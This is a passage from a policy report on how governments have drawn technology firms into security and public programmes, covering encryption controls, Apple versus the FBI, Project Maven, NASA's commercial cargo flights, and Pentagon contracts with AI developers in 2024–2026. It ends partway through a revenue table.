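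Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed 11 people who took part in the dispute and concluded that industry's fear of losing foreign markets most likely caused the policy to fail. A 1993 industry count found 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. In 1997 the European Commission rejected key escrow and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse it, so American firms could not expect their competitors to face the same rule. A 1998 study by the Economic Strategy Institute forecast that export controls would cost the United States between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years.

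Eleven interviews conducted more than twenty years later are weak evidence, and one of the NSA officials interviewed gave more credit to court rulings and public anger about privacy than to industry. Baker thought nobody had examined industry's claim closely. He suggested that firms could have deposited the keys for products sold in Turkey with the Turkish authorities. But Bruce McConnell, who was better placed than most to know because he co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, also named industry as the biggest factor.

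The administration relaxed export controls on encryption in stages. It moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996, and two years later it let firms export 56-bit products without a licence or a plan for key recovery. In January 2000 it allowed them to sell almost any encryption product to private customers abroad. By then more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries made or distributed such products. The controls had delayed the spread of strong encryption. They had also weakened products sold at home, because some firms found it too expensive to make two versions and sold the weak one to everybody. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force many websites and phones to use the weak 1990s keys.

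Congress got further with the narrower Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, which required telephone companies to keep their networks open to lawful wiretaps as they moved to digital equipment. In return, privacy groups won an exception under which a company did not have to decrypt a customer's call unless it had supplied the encryption and held the information needed to do so.

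### What firms changed after Snowden

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists documents showing that the agency had found other ways to reach private data. The NSA obtained emails, chats and files from Google, Facebook, Apple and other companies through a programme called PRISM, which began in 2007. Google and Apple denied involvement. The documents credited PRISM with more than 77,000 intelligence reports, which gives some idea of how much the government stood to lose. The NSA also worked to break commercial encryption and insert weaknesses into products under another programme, BULLRUN. Jarvis and Martin suggest that the agency may have invested more in covert methods because it had lost the public argument over key escrow.

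RSA, one of Clipper's loudest opponents, had made a suspect random-number generator the default in one of its products. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the company $10 million to do so, more than a third of the relevant division's earnings the previous year. RSA denied knowingly weakening its product. If Reuters was right, a small payment secured the cooperation from RSA that the Clipper campaign had failed to win. The division depended heavily on the money, and customers who didn't know about the arrangement had no reason to leave.

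After Snowden's leaks, customers knew about the surveillance. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated in August 2013 that American cloud companies could lose roughly $22 billion to $35 billion in sales over three years. The estimate was a guess based on early surveys, and the big American cloud businesses kept growing, but some buyers left. In 2014 the German government decided to end a contract with the American telephone company Verizon, citing concern about surveillance.

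Firms responded by reducing the data they could hand over. Many began encrypting connections to their websites, and Google encrypted the traffic between its data centres. In September 2014 Apple announced that new iPhone software would encrypt the phone's contents by default, with a key that depended on the owner's passcode. Apple had previously extracted data from locked phones under court order, but it could not do so on phones running the new software. Google announced a similar change to Android within days.

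The FBI's director, James Comey, said such features would "allow people to place themselves beyond the law". He had a serious point, because a judge can approve a search of someone's house or bank records, but Apple had decided by itself that investigators with a warrant might get nothing from a phone. Comey asked Congress to make companies keep a way in for investigators with a warrant, but Congress passed no such law.

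### Apple and the FBI, 2016

In December 2015 Syed Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, before police shot them dead. The FBI recovered an iPhone that belonged to Farook's employer, the county government. The county agreed to a search and the FBI had a warrant, but nobody knew the passcode, and the phone might make its data permanently unreadable after ten wrong guesses. (Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* traces the dispute that followed back to the Clipper years.)

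On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would turn off an iPhone's ten-guess passcode limit, remove the delays between guesses and let the FBI enter guesses by computer. A four-digit passcode has only 10,000 possible values, so a computer could then find the right one in well under an hour. The FBI could not easily write the software itself, because iPhones accept only system software that Apple has digitally signed.

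The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work when no other law settles the matter. In 1977 the Supreme Court used the act to make the New York Telephone Company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how heavy the burden on it would be, and whether the FBI could manage without its help.

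Apple replied that this order went much further than the one to the telephone company, which had lent the FBI lines and skills it already had. Apple would have to create a product it considered dangerous, which would take six to ten staff two to four weeks. Congress had debated imposing such duties but had not done so. Apple also argued that forcing it to write code violated its freedom of speech, drawing on a 1996 ruling that source code is speech, made in a challenge to the encryption export rules. It worried most about the demands that would follow, since the Manhattan district attorney alone had about 175 locked phones and foreign governments could demand the same software.

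The Justice Department answered that it was asking about one phone, whose owner had agreed to the search and whose user was dead. It said Apple could keep the software on its own premises and destroy it afterwards. It also argued that a few weeks' work was a light burden for one of the world's richest companies, that Apple had made its help necessary by the way it designed the phone, and that Congress's silence did not take away a power courts already had. Prosecutors accused Apple of putting its business model and marketing ahead of a terrorism investigation. Apple denied this, but Jarvis and Martin think that after Snowden's disclosures American companies probably did see independence from their government as a condition of selling abroad.

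No court settled the argument. At the end of February a magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused to make Apple unlock a phone in a drugs case, but his decision did not bind the court in California. On 21 March, the day before the hearing there, the government asked for a postponement because an outside party had shown it a possible way into the phone in the California case. A week later it reported success and dropped its request for Apple's help. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that the FBI had not consulted all of its technical staff before going to court, and that one of its units had known of a contractor close to a solution.

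### Project Maven, 2018

Google's dispute with the Pentagon began inside the company. In April 2017 the Pentagon had launched Project Maven, which used machine learning to find vehicles, people and other objects in drone video, because its analysts had far more footage than they could watch. Google joined as a subcontractor, and most of its staff learned of the work only in early 2018. Managers told them that the software flagged images for people to review, that its uses were "non-offensive", and that the contract was worth $9 million. Internal emails that journalists obtained put the initial value at $15 million and included a projection that it would reach $250 million a year.

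Google's parent company, Alphabet, had sales of about $137 billion in 2018. The initial contract was roughly 0.01 per cent of that, and even the hoped-for $250 million would have been less than 0.2 per cent. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for warfare. They made up less than 5 per cent of Alphabet's staff, and only about a dozen people resigned. But the protesters included AI researchers whom competitors would gladly have hired, so Google risked losing people worth more to it than the contract.

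In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later it published a set of AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that breached international norms, a pledge it withdrew in 2025. The principles allowed other military work, including cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

The Pentagon's supporters thought the protesters had misjudged the consequences. Robert Work, who had set up Maven as deputy defence secretary, argued that the software could save lives by helping analysts understand what they were seeing. He also asked why Google would refuse its own country's military while opening an AI centre in China, whose armed forces, he said, would end up with the results. The employees answered that software for sorting drone footage could later help to choose targets, and that users around the world trusted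 Google with their data.

Maven continued without Google. The data-analysis company Palantir reportedly took over Google's part, and Microsoft, Amazon and Anduril, a new defence firm, won work on the project. In 2019 Microsoft employees objected to a contract to adapt the company's augmented-reality headset for soldiers, but Microsoft kept it.

### The Defense Innovation Unit and the faster contracts

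The Pentagon began trying to win over commercial technology firms before the Maven dispute. In April 2015 it opened an office in Silicon Valley, now called the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), to make it easier for them to do business with the military. A firm answers a short description of a military problem with no more than about five pages or 15 slides. If officials like the idea, they invite the firm to pitch it, then negotiate an agreement to build and test a prototype.

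These deals are other transaction agreements, in which the two sides write the terms from scratch and can leave out demands such as a special accounting system. For a prototype, the Pentagon must meet at least one of four conditions:

- a non-profit research institution or a firm that does not usually sell to the Pentagon takes part
- all the significant participants are small businesses or such firms
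- industry shares the cost
- a senior official approves the deal because of exceptional circumstances

The Pentagon can order production from a firm without a new competition if it chose the firm competitively for the prototype and the prototype succeeded. A small pilot can therefore lead to a much larger sale.

GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) records 450 prototype agreements from fiscal year 2016 to 2023, worth about $1.7 billion, or an average of $3.8 million each. Sixty-two of them, or 14 per cent, led to production. The Defense Innovation Unit itself reports a success rate of 51 per cent because it counts projects rather than agreements, and only projects with at least one finished prototype. The 14 per cent figure understates the unit's success, since some prototypes were still under way and several firms often work on the same project, but it is closer to the odds a firm faced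 when it signed.

The number of prototypes moving into military use each year rose from eight in fiscal year 2021 to 17 in 2022, according to the unit's annual report, which appears in Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Defense Innovation Unit Annual Report 2022* (2023). Defense Daily reports that it fell to ten in 2023, even though spending on new prototypes more than doubled to $502.5 million. The unit's director, Doug Beck, told Congress that it reached 13 in 2024.

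Speed was the unit's main selling point, but GAO found that it took an average of 172 days to award agreements, against a target of 60 to 90. Two firms finished prototypes of a small underwater drone in 2019, but the Navy did not give either of them a production contract until 2023, when one received it. A start-up might run out of money in four years, and a large company that could wait would be unlikely to plan its business around such a small, uncertain sale.

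The Defense Innovation Unit says its prototypes have attracted more than $68 billion of private investment. Investors might have backed many of the firms involved anyway, but a military contract can plausibly help an unknown company prove itself, which Apple and Google did not need to do.

Use of these agreements has spread far beyond the unit. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) puts the Pentagon's spending commitments through them at $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 and more than $18 billion in 2024. Most of the money pays for prototypes, and the Pentagon cannot say how many of those led to production. The Pentagon reported 48 standard production contracts that had followed from prototypes, but GAO found that only seven qualified.

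The growth also does not prove that new kinds of firm were signing up. Between 2021 and 2024 ten recipients accounted for 57 per cent of the money. Four were managers of industry consortia, which pass most of their share on to members, and four were established defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin. The other two were Microsoft and the drug company AstraZeneca. Microsoft's biggest such deal was for the headset its employees had protested against. The Army set a ceiling of $21.9 billion on that deal but, after technical problems, had committed only about $1.4 billion by April 2025.

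Easier terms also tend to end when production begins. Of 18 weapons projects that GAO examined, ten had moved or planned to move from these agreements to standard contracts, partly because officials wanted to see the contractors' costs. A commercial firm that does well with a prototype may then face the rules that had kept it away. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the department had never turned its newer buying methods into a repeatable process.

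### When compulsion works, and when another supplier will do

The government did best when it asked for something a firm already had. Telephone companies could open their lines to a wiretap, and Apple handed over copies of Farook's data from its own servers. Compelling a firm to build something new was harder, and Apple's designs after 2014 meant that it could help with a locked phone only by building something new. A firm can therefore prepare for a legal demand years in advance through the way it designs its products. A clear statute covering all manufacturers might have compelled Apple to help, as the 1994 wiretap law compelled telephone companies. Without one, the FBI had to rely on a judge's reading of a law from 1789.

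The government could also turn to another supplier when one willing supplier was enough. It bought a way into Farook's phone from a contractor, and it replaced Google on Maven early in the project. Anthropic was harder to replace in 2026 because commanders already relied on Claude. Clipper, by contrast, needed nearly every maker of telephones and software to take part, because customers could avoid it if even one company, in any country, sold encryption without escrow.

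Defence supply resembles Project Maven, because a ministry refused by one developer can often buy a comparable model from another. Testing and protecting frontier models is more like the Clipper chip, because other developers can't make up for one that refuses to cooperate. Officials learn nothing about that developer's model by testing a competitor's, and if its security is poor, a thief can steal a frontier model however well the others protect theirs.

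## How governments drew firms into biodefence and spaceflight, 2004–2020

In both biodefence and spaceflight, the American government set out to attract firms that were reluctant or new. Its first large biodefence contract failed, and it changed its terms. In spaceflight it succeeded so well that it came to depend on one of the firms it had helped. These two cases test whether a government's influence over technology firms only weakens as their other markets grow, as the disputes over microchips and encryption suggest.

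### Why drug companies avoided biodefence

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores made 22 people in the United States ill and killed five of them. The country already had a licensed anthrax vaccine, but it required six doses over 18 months, and health officials wanted one that required no more than three doses. Such a vaccine had hardly any private customers. The only large buyers were the Pentagon, which vaccinated troops, and the government's emergency stockpile for civilians.

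Developing a vaccine could take 15 years and cost between $500 million and $1.2 billion, according to GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007). A large drug company could spend the same money on a medicine for millions of private patients. If it chose biodefence, it risked finishing a product that the government, its only customer, no longer wanted.

Congress tried to remove that risk with the Project BioShield Act of 2004, which set up a $5.6 billion programme. The act used advance purchase commitments, in which a buyer promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, at an agreed price, if it meets certain requirements. Officials could sign a contract up to eight years before they expected the product to be licensed. But they paid only on delivery and could cancel without paying if the firm missed the requirements or the deadline, so the firm bore the cost of any failure in development.

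### The VaxGen contract

In November 2004 the Department of Health and Human Services awarded the first big BioShield contract to VaxGen, a small Californian biotechnology firm. The department promised $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, with the first 25 million doses due within two years. VaxGen was at least a year from finishing the mid-stage trials that would determine the right dose.

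The two sides had very different ideas of the odds. One official put the chance of success at 80 to 90 per cent, while a key VaxGen official told GAO that the company had put it at 10 to 15 per cent. Industry experts thought a vaccine at that stage generally had a 30 per cent chance and needed another five to eight years. Multiplying the contract's value by each probability shows how much the disagreement mattered:

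| Whose estimate | Chance of success | Expected payment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Government official | 80–90% | $702–790 million |
| Industry experts | 30% | $263 million |
| VaxGen | 10–15% | $88–132 million |

Given the experts' odds, a company paying the full cost of development would have expected to lose money even at the low end of the cost range. VaxGen was somewhat better off because earlier government contracts reimbursed part of its research. VaxGen told GAO it had counted on officials to relax the timetable.

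Officials extended the deadlines by two years, but VaxGen could not show that its vaccine would stay stable. Its staff never exceeded 120, and its chief scientist left at a critical point. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the government agency that licenses medicines, added to the confusion because it had not decided what evidence it would need before allowing the vaccine's use in an emergency. It issued its final guidance only in July 2007.

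In November 2006 the FDA blocked VaxGen's next trial, and on 19 December the health department cancelled the company's anthrax vaccine contract. President Bush signed a law meant to revive the programme the same day, according to CIDRAP News' *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006). GAO's Keith Rhodes had warned in May that payment on delivery put the whole financial burden on the contractor, according to Government Executive's *Continuing flaws in anthrax programs cited* (2006). He feared that trouble with the first big contract would deter other firms.

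### Milestone payments and tradable vouchers

The new law allowed the government to pay up to half of a BioShield contract before delivery, as the firm reached agreed milestones. A firm with an $800 million contract could therefore receive up to $400 million in milestone payments. If it failed after earning half of that, it would keep $200 million, whereas under the original rules it would have received nothing. The law also gave the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a new agency within the health department, the power to fund advanced development directly.

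Milestones reduce a firm's losses if the science fails, but they don't guarantee that the government will still want the product in ten years. BioShield's first fund was available for a decade. A 2013 law then authorised $2.8 billion for the next five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* (2014). That matches the first fund's average of $560 million a year, but an authorisation only permits Congress to vote the money later. Congress had also diverted some of the original purchase money to other uses, a practice that the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Project BioShield* lists among the programme's unresolved issues.

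Priority review vouchers reward a firm without making it rely on future government orders. Congress created them in 2007 for treatments of neglected tropical diseases and extended them to some biodefence products in 2016. A firm that wins approval for an eligible treatment receives a voucher for a faster FDA review of a different product. It can use the voucher or sell it.

GAO gives the usual length of an FDA vaccine review as ten months, or six with priority, so a voucher might save about four months. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a large company is about to submit a diabetes drug that will earn a profit of $30 million a month until its patent expires on a fixed date. Starting sales four months earlier would add about $120 million in profit. A small firm with a new anthrax treatment could sell its voucher to the company for $90 million, and the company would still gain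 $30 million, less the FDA's fee. The small firm would have earned $90 million from the diabetes market without selling the government any doses. This example ignores the lower value of profits that arrive years later.

A voucher costs the government little in cash, though FDA staff have to put one application ahead of others. It is worth most to companies with large commercial businesses, which are the hardest to attract with small government orders. But a firm gets its voucher only after approval, so it still has to pay for the trials. The voucher speeds up the FDA's decision without making approval more likely. Vouchers also sell for less if too many come onto the market.

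### Operation Warp Speed and Pfizer's refusal

The government was in a much stronger position to attract firms during the COVID-19 pandemic than it had been with anthrax, because every country wanted a vaccine. In May 2020 the Pentagon and the health department announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint effort to get one quickly. They had committed at least $20 billion by March 2021, mostly to six companies, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). Awards between March and June 2020 generally paid for development, and those in the second half of the year generally paid for manufacturing or doses. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes the several technologies that the candidates used. Because of this variety, the failure of one approach would not have ended the programme. The FDA authorised two of the vaccines in December 2020 and a third within the next three months.

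Pfizer accepted an advance order for its vaccine but refused public money to develop it. In CSIS's *Book Event*, its chief executive, Albert Bourla, said he wanted to spare his scientists the committees that would have come with the money. He also wanted to keep Pfizer out of the argument over whether a vaccine should arrive before the 2020 election, though he admitted he hadn't had much success with that. Bourla said Pfizer had put more than $2 billion at risk, about a quarter of its research spending in a normal year. In September 2020 he said that losing it would be painful but wouldn't break the company, according to The Week's *Pfizer CEO*.

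The government agreed to pay about as much per dose for Pfizer's vaccine, which the company developed with its own money, as for Moderna's, which the government helped to develop. According to contract figures from the Congressional Research Service (2020), Pfizer and its partner BioNTech were to receive $1.9 billion for 100 million doses, or $19 each. Moderna, a much smaller company, charged $15.50 a dose for 200 million doses but also received $955 million for development, which brings the total to about $20 a dose. The comparison covers only orders placed by December 2020, and the two companies may have negotiated different prices for other reasons. Still, it suggests that Pfizer gave up little by funding its own research, and that the government saved little as a result.

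Bourla later suggested that officials had been slow to clear obstacles for Pfizer because it had turned down their funding, as Citeline's *Pfizer’s Arms-Length Attitude Toward Operation Warp Speed* reports. Seventeen days before its first delivery was due, Pfizer was on course to miss a deadline, according to WGCU's *The U.S. Paid Billions To Get Enough COVID Vaccines Last Fall* (2021).

Warp Speed is weak evidence that advance orders can attract firms to products only a state would buy. Pfizer made more than 3 billion doses in the first year, about thirty times the first American order, and would probably have developed its vaccine without that order. The programme also left doubts about the government as a long-term customer. Mediaite's *Pfizer CEO Floats ‘Warp Speed’ Nobel Prize for Trump* notes that in 2025 the Trump administration cut $500 million of projects using the technology behind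 Pfizer's vaccine.

### How NASA paid for commercial cargo flights

NASA had a clearer long-term need. It planned to retire the Space Shuttle in 2010 and expected to fall about 40 tonnes short of the cargo the International Space Station would need over the next five years, according to GAO's *NASA* (2009). In 2006 it invited companies to develop their own rockets and cargo craft with a share of $500 million in public money, and twenty responded.

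The terms, which Hackler (2014), in *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services*, sets out in detail, differed from an ordinary NASA contract in several ways:

- NASA described the service it needed and left the design to the company.
- It paid a fixed sum for each completed milestone, so the company bore any cost overrun.
- The company had to raise private capital as well.
- It kept far more of its intellectual property than usual and could sell flights to other customers.
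- NASA gave up its usual right to cancel whenever it liked.

A venture capitalist who advised NASA told its engineers that a company's ability to raise money mattered more than its technical ability. NASA chose SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler in the first round, but Rocketplane Kistler could not raise enough private funding. NASA ended its agreement with the firm in October 2007 and replaced it with Orbital Sciences a few months later. Because the early milestones included raising capital, NASA learned of the shortfall before it had spent most of the money intended for the firm.

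In December 2008 NASA signed supply contracts with both remaining firms, more than three years before either had delivered anything to the station. SpaceX was to make 12 flights for $1.6 billion and Orbital eight for $1.9 billion. NASA's development payments had helped the firms build their vehicles, and the contracts now gave them a customer. SpaceX reached the station in May 2012. By August it had completed all 40 of its milestones, for total payments of $396 million, according to Lindenmoyer, Horkachuck and colleagues (2013), in *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) Program Lessons Learned*. Orbital followed in 2013. NASA spent about $788 million developing the two systems, and the companies put in roughly $1 billion.

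Admirers of the programme often claim that it made SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket ten times cheaper to develop. The claim rests on NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011), which used a computer model to predict what developing the rocket by different methods would have cost. The model's first run estimated $3.98 billion for a traditional NASA project and $1.70 billion for a more commercial one. SpaceX had spent about $390 million, including work on an earlier rocket. Zapata's *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program* reports that NASA verified this figure.

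NASA staff then visited SpaceX, found errors in their inputs to the model, and reran it. The traditional estimate fell to $1.38 billion, against $443 million for a fixed-price project. This threefold gap overstates the difference, because the traditional figure includes $483 million for the contractor's fee, programme support and contingencies, which the fixed-price figure excludes. Without those items, the traditional estimate is about $900 million, roughly twice the fixed-price one. The model also assumes that a fixed-price project has stable requirements and an efficient team, so it can't show that the contract produced them. SpaceX clearly built the rocket cheaply, but the estimates don't show how much of the saving came from NASA's terms and how much from SpaceX.

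The price of the flights is firmer evidence. Zapata calculated that each kilogram delivered to the space station up to June 2017 cost NASA about $89,000 with SpaceX and $135,000 with Orbital, compared with $272,000 with the Shuttle. These figures include failed launches, for which NASA paid almost the full price.

### How NASA came to depend on SpaceX

The cargo programme was at first a secondary effort. NASA mainly hoped to reach the station after the Shuttle through Constellation, a government programme to build new rockets and a crew capsule. Constellation fell behind schedule, and President Obama cancelled it in 2010. By spring 2011 NASA was telling Congress that it depended on its commercial suppliers, who had become, in Hackler's words, "too important to fail".

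SpaceX meanwhile found other customers. American firms won none of the world's commercial launches in 2011 and about two-thirds in 2017, partly because of Falcon 9's low prices. In 2014 SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, told Congress that the company had contracts for nearly 50 missions worth about $5 billion, according to SpaceRef. NASA's 2008 cargo contract was worth about a third as much. In 2025 Musk expected NASA to provide roughly $1.1 billion of SpaceX's $15.5 billion in revenue, or 7 per cent, though the Pentagon was also a large customer.

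NASA's alternatives to SpaceX did not keep up. Boeing's crew capsule, Starliner, first flew astronauts in 2024, but NASA judged it too risky to bring them home, and they returned in SpaceX's Dragon. Orbital's successor, Northrop Grumman, ran out of its own rockets and began launching its cargo craft on SpaceX's Falcon 9 that year, so one of NASA's two cargo suppliers now depended on the other to reach orbit.

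In June 2025 President Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts during a public quarrel. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon, then the only American craft regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours. Carrying it out would have lost SpaceX valuable government business, but NASA would have had to rely on Russia again to carry its crews.

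The terms that had attracted SpaceX made this dependence harder to end. NASA buys transport from SpaceX and owns neither the vehicle nor most of the design, so it can't require a second manufacturer for Dragon the way the Pentagon once required them for microchips. NASA could have protected itself better by paying to keep a second supplier fully independent, but that would have used up some of the savings.

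### Which conditions AI evaluation and model security meet

These programmes worked best when the government was a credible long-term buyer, paid something before delivery, offered rewards that firms could use in their commercial business, and had more than one supplier. A programme can succeed without meeting all four conditions, as Pfizer showed by paying for its own development. The table shows how the same conditions apply to testing frontier AI models and protecting them from theft.

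| Condition | VaxGen contract | Warp Speed | NASA cargo | AI evaluation | Model security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible long-term buyer | Doubtful | For the emergency | Yes | No purchase | Little purchase |
| Payment before delivery | No | Yes, for firms that wanted it | Yes | Rarely needed | Rarely needed |
| Reward usable in commercial market | Little | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Partly |
| More than one supplier | One purchase contract | Six | Two | No substitute for each developer | No substitute for each developer |

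The first condition is mostly missing because the government isn't buying a product. Officials ask developers to let them test models already built for other customers, and to spend more on their own security to better protect the weights. A government could pay for either, but it would need to commit a budget for many generations of models, and BioShield shows how hard such a commitment is to keep.

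Early payment would change little for the largest developers. They resemble Pfizer more than VaxGen, since they can raise money themselves and may dislike the conditions attached to public funds. NASA's method suits smaller firms that make testing tools or secure hardware, because they may have a good design but too little capital. Milestone payments could help several of them reach the market, where developers and governments could buy their products.

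Having several suppliers helped in biodefence and spaceflight because the government didn't need all of them to succeed. Operation Warp Speed would have succeeded with two or three good vaccines out of six. In AI testing and security, one developer can't substitute for another, so a reward scheme has to appeal to even the most reluctant developer.

Commercial rewards are the most promising of the four. A developer already wants to stop rivals from stealing its weights, and good security reassures business customers. It has less reason to pay for protection against a foreign intelligence service, because much of the harm from such a theft would fall on other people. The commercial benefit of evaluation is less certain, since a bad result may delay a release even though a good one may help sales. A government could strengthen these incentives by offering something the developer values in its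 main business, such as a faster permit, much as a voucher rewards a drug company with an earlier launch.

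## Defence contracts with AI developers, 2024–2026

Frontier AI developers moved towards defence work from 2024, although it brought them little money. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all relaxed their rules against military use. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each, and several developers also offered their products to civilian agencies for a dollar or less. The government obtained capable products cheaply, but it apparently received no promise of outside testing or better-protected model weights.

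### How four developers relaxed their rules on military use

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses. The company then deleted those words but kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons or harm people. It said a few broad principles would be easier for users to apply, and some national security work, such as a project with DARPA to protect open-source software, fitted its mission.

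Anthropic announced in June 2024 that it would make exceptions to its general restrictions for selected government agencies. They could use its Claude models to analyse foreign intelligence, for example to detect covert influence campaigns or get early warning of military action, but not to design weapons or conduct domestic surveillance. Anthropic called these uses beneficial and said it would fit the restrictions to each agency's mission and legal powers. Its intelligence work may have started earlier, as Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* dates its collaboration with the CIA to late 2023 at the latest.

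Meta published the weights of its Llama models under a licence that barred military use and espionage. In November 2024 it allowed American defence and intelligence agencies and their contractors to use the models. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military chatbot on Llama. Anyone could download the weights, so the ban had mainly restrained people who chose to follow the licence. Meta said it wanted to support American security, and that the world would be better off adopting American open models than Chinese ones.

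Google dropped its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that global competition for AI leadership was growing and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to work together on AI that supports national security.

Competition probably made each change easier than the one before. A Google engineer who objected to Project Maven in 2018 could look for a job at an AI company that avoided military work. By early 2025 few leading developers still avoided it, so each risked losing fewer staff by taking it on. Existing sales can't explain the shift. Fortune (2024) put the Pentagon's AI contracts at roughly $670 million for the two years after ChatGPT's launch, when defence and security agencies were using hundreds of AI companies.

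### What the Pentagon ordered in 2025

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed agreements with OpenAI in June 2025 and with the other three developers in July. CDAO (2025) announced that the companies would help develop "agentic" workflows, in which an AI system carries out a multi-step task largely by itself. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) describes the July awards as fixed-amount prototype agreements. They were other transaction agreements, the flexible contracts that the Defense Innovation Unit also uses.

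The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million on each agreement, but at the start it legally committed only $1,999,998 to each company, about 1 per cent of that ceiling. The total for all four was about $8 million. By the end of March 2026 the sum committed to OpenAI had risen by one dollar, according to HigherGov, a website that republishes federal award records. The notices listed July 2026 as the expected completion date, but the award records list an end date of June 2027 for OpenAI and, according to HigherGov, listed July 2027 for Anthropic. The Pentagon had cancelled Anthropic's contract by the end of February 2026.

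These records may be incomplete. Poulson points out that "other transaction" agreements do not appear on USAspending.gov, the government's main public spending website, and that in early 2026 officials began requiring a login for the database that did list them. He also found an OpenAI contract that had gone almost unnoticed. HigherGov lists it as a one-year agreement from October 2025 to train staff at US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, to use AI. It was worth $3.5 million, about 75 per cent more than the Pentagon had committed under the $200 million deal.

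More is known about the work because a news outlet sued for the contracts. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The companies were to build prototypes for uses from logistics to intelligence and combat, and they also agreed to advise the Pentagon. They would brief officials on how well their models performed and where the technology was heading, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, and take part in tabletop exercises, which are games that simulate a crisis. In return, the Pentagon could brief them on its operations, the threats it faced and its plans for buying AI.

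The companies described milder uses when they announced the deals. OpenAI mentioned health care for service members, data on purchasing programmes and cyber defence, and said every use had to comply with its policies. But the Pentagon also used Anthropic's models to analyse imagery and other intelligence data under the pilot, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

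In early 2026 the Pentagon set out to move these prototypes onto its classified networks. Anthropic refused the terms, and OpenAI agreed to an amendment, dated 27 February, that provides for its engineers to work alongside military staff, including at the regional headquarters that direct combat operations. By May the Pentagon had announced classified-network agreements with eight firms (Los Angeles Times, *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon*, 2026). The Pentagon did not disclose the sums, and some of the firms did not yet have a formal contract. That week, hundreds of Google employees had asked their chief executive to refuse classified work. Google went ahead, although it had given up Maven after a similar protest in 2018.

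### A request for a model that rarely refuses

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a weapon. This is one of their main safeguards against misuse, but a model can't verify who is asking, so it may also refuse an officer with a legitimate reason.

The Pentagon released a contract document that called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI accepted this clause. OpenAI said that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the final contract left it out. The Pentagon also denied that the clause was in force. However, The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received was labelled a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that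 the document was the signed version but withdrew the confirmation hours later.

It is therefore unclear what OpenAI signed, but OpenAI said that the Pentagon had proposed the wording, which shows what the department wanted. The request was understandable for a system that only vetted staff would use. But it would also have created a model with weaker safeguards, so a spy who copied its weights would not have had to remove the usual safeguards. A defence ministry that buys such a model has more reason to insist that the weights be protected.

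### The Tradewinds route

The Pentagon has also made it much quicker for AI companies to sell to it. Infobae, drawing on Wired's reporting, describes a CDAO programme called Tradewinds. A company uploads a video of up to five minutes explaining how its product meets one of the Pentagon's current priorities. Assessors review the videos at least once a month and add the best to an online marketplace open only to government staff.

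Federal buyers must normally invite competing offers before they award a contract. A product in the Tradewinds marketplace counts as having already won a competition, so any Pentagon office can go straight to negotiating a contract, often an other transaction agreement. Officials have sometimes awarded these contracts in less than a week, far faster than the Defense Innovation Unit does. By February 2026, buyers had used the marketplace to make awards worth more than $3.26 billion.

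OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all take part in Tradewinds, but none has confirmed that it obtained its 2025 agreement through the programme. Under the Biden administration, Tradewinds sought products that promoted a culture of responsible AI and offered safeguards, but in 2026 it asked for technology to make forces more lethal and for AI agents to help select targets. A developer that had built a product around the earlier priorities would have found less demand for it two years later.

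### The contracts as a share of revenue

In May 2026 Anthropic stated that its run rate, or recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had passed $47 billion. The agreement's $200 million ceiling equals about 0.4 per cent of that. The agreement was to last two years, so it would have brought in at most $100 million a year on average, or 0.2 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other dates and for OpenAI. Its last column uses the roughly $2 million that the Pentagon is known to have committed to each company.

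| Developer and date | Annualised revenue | Source of the figure | Full ceiling | Ceiling spread over two years | Money committed |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | $9 billion | An investor, unconfirmed | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.02% |
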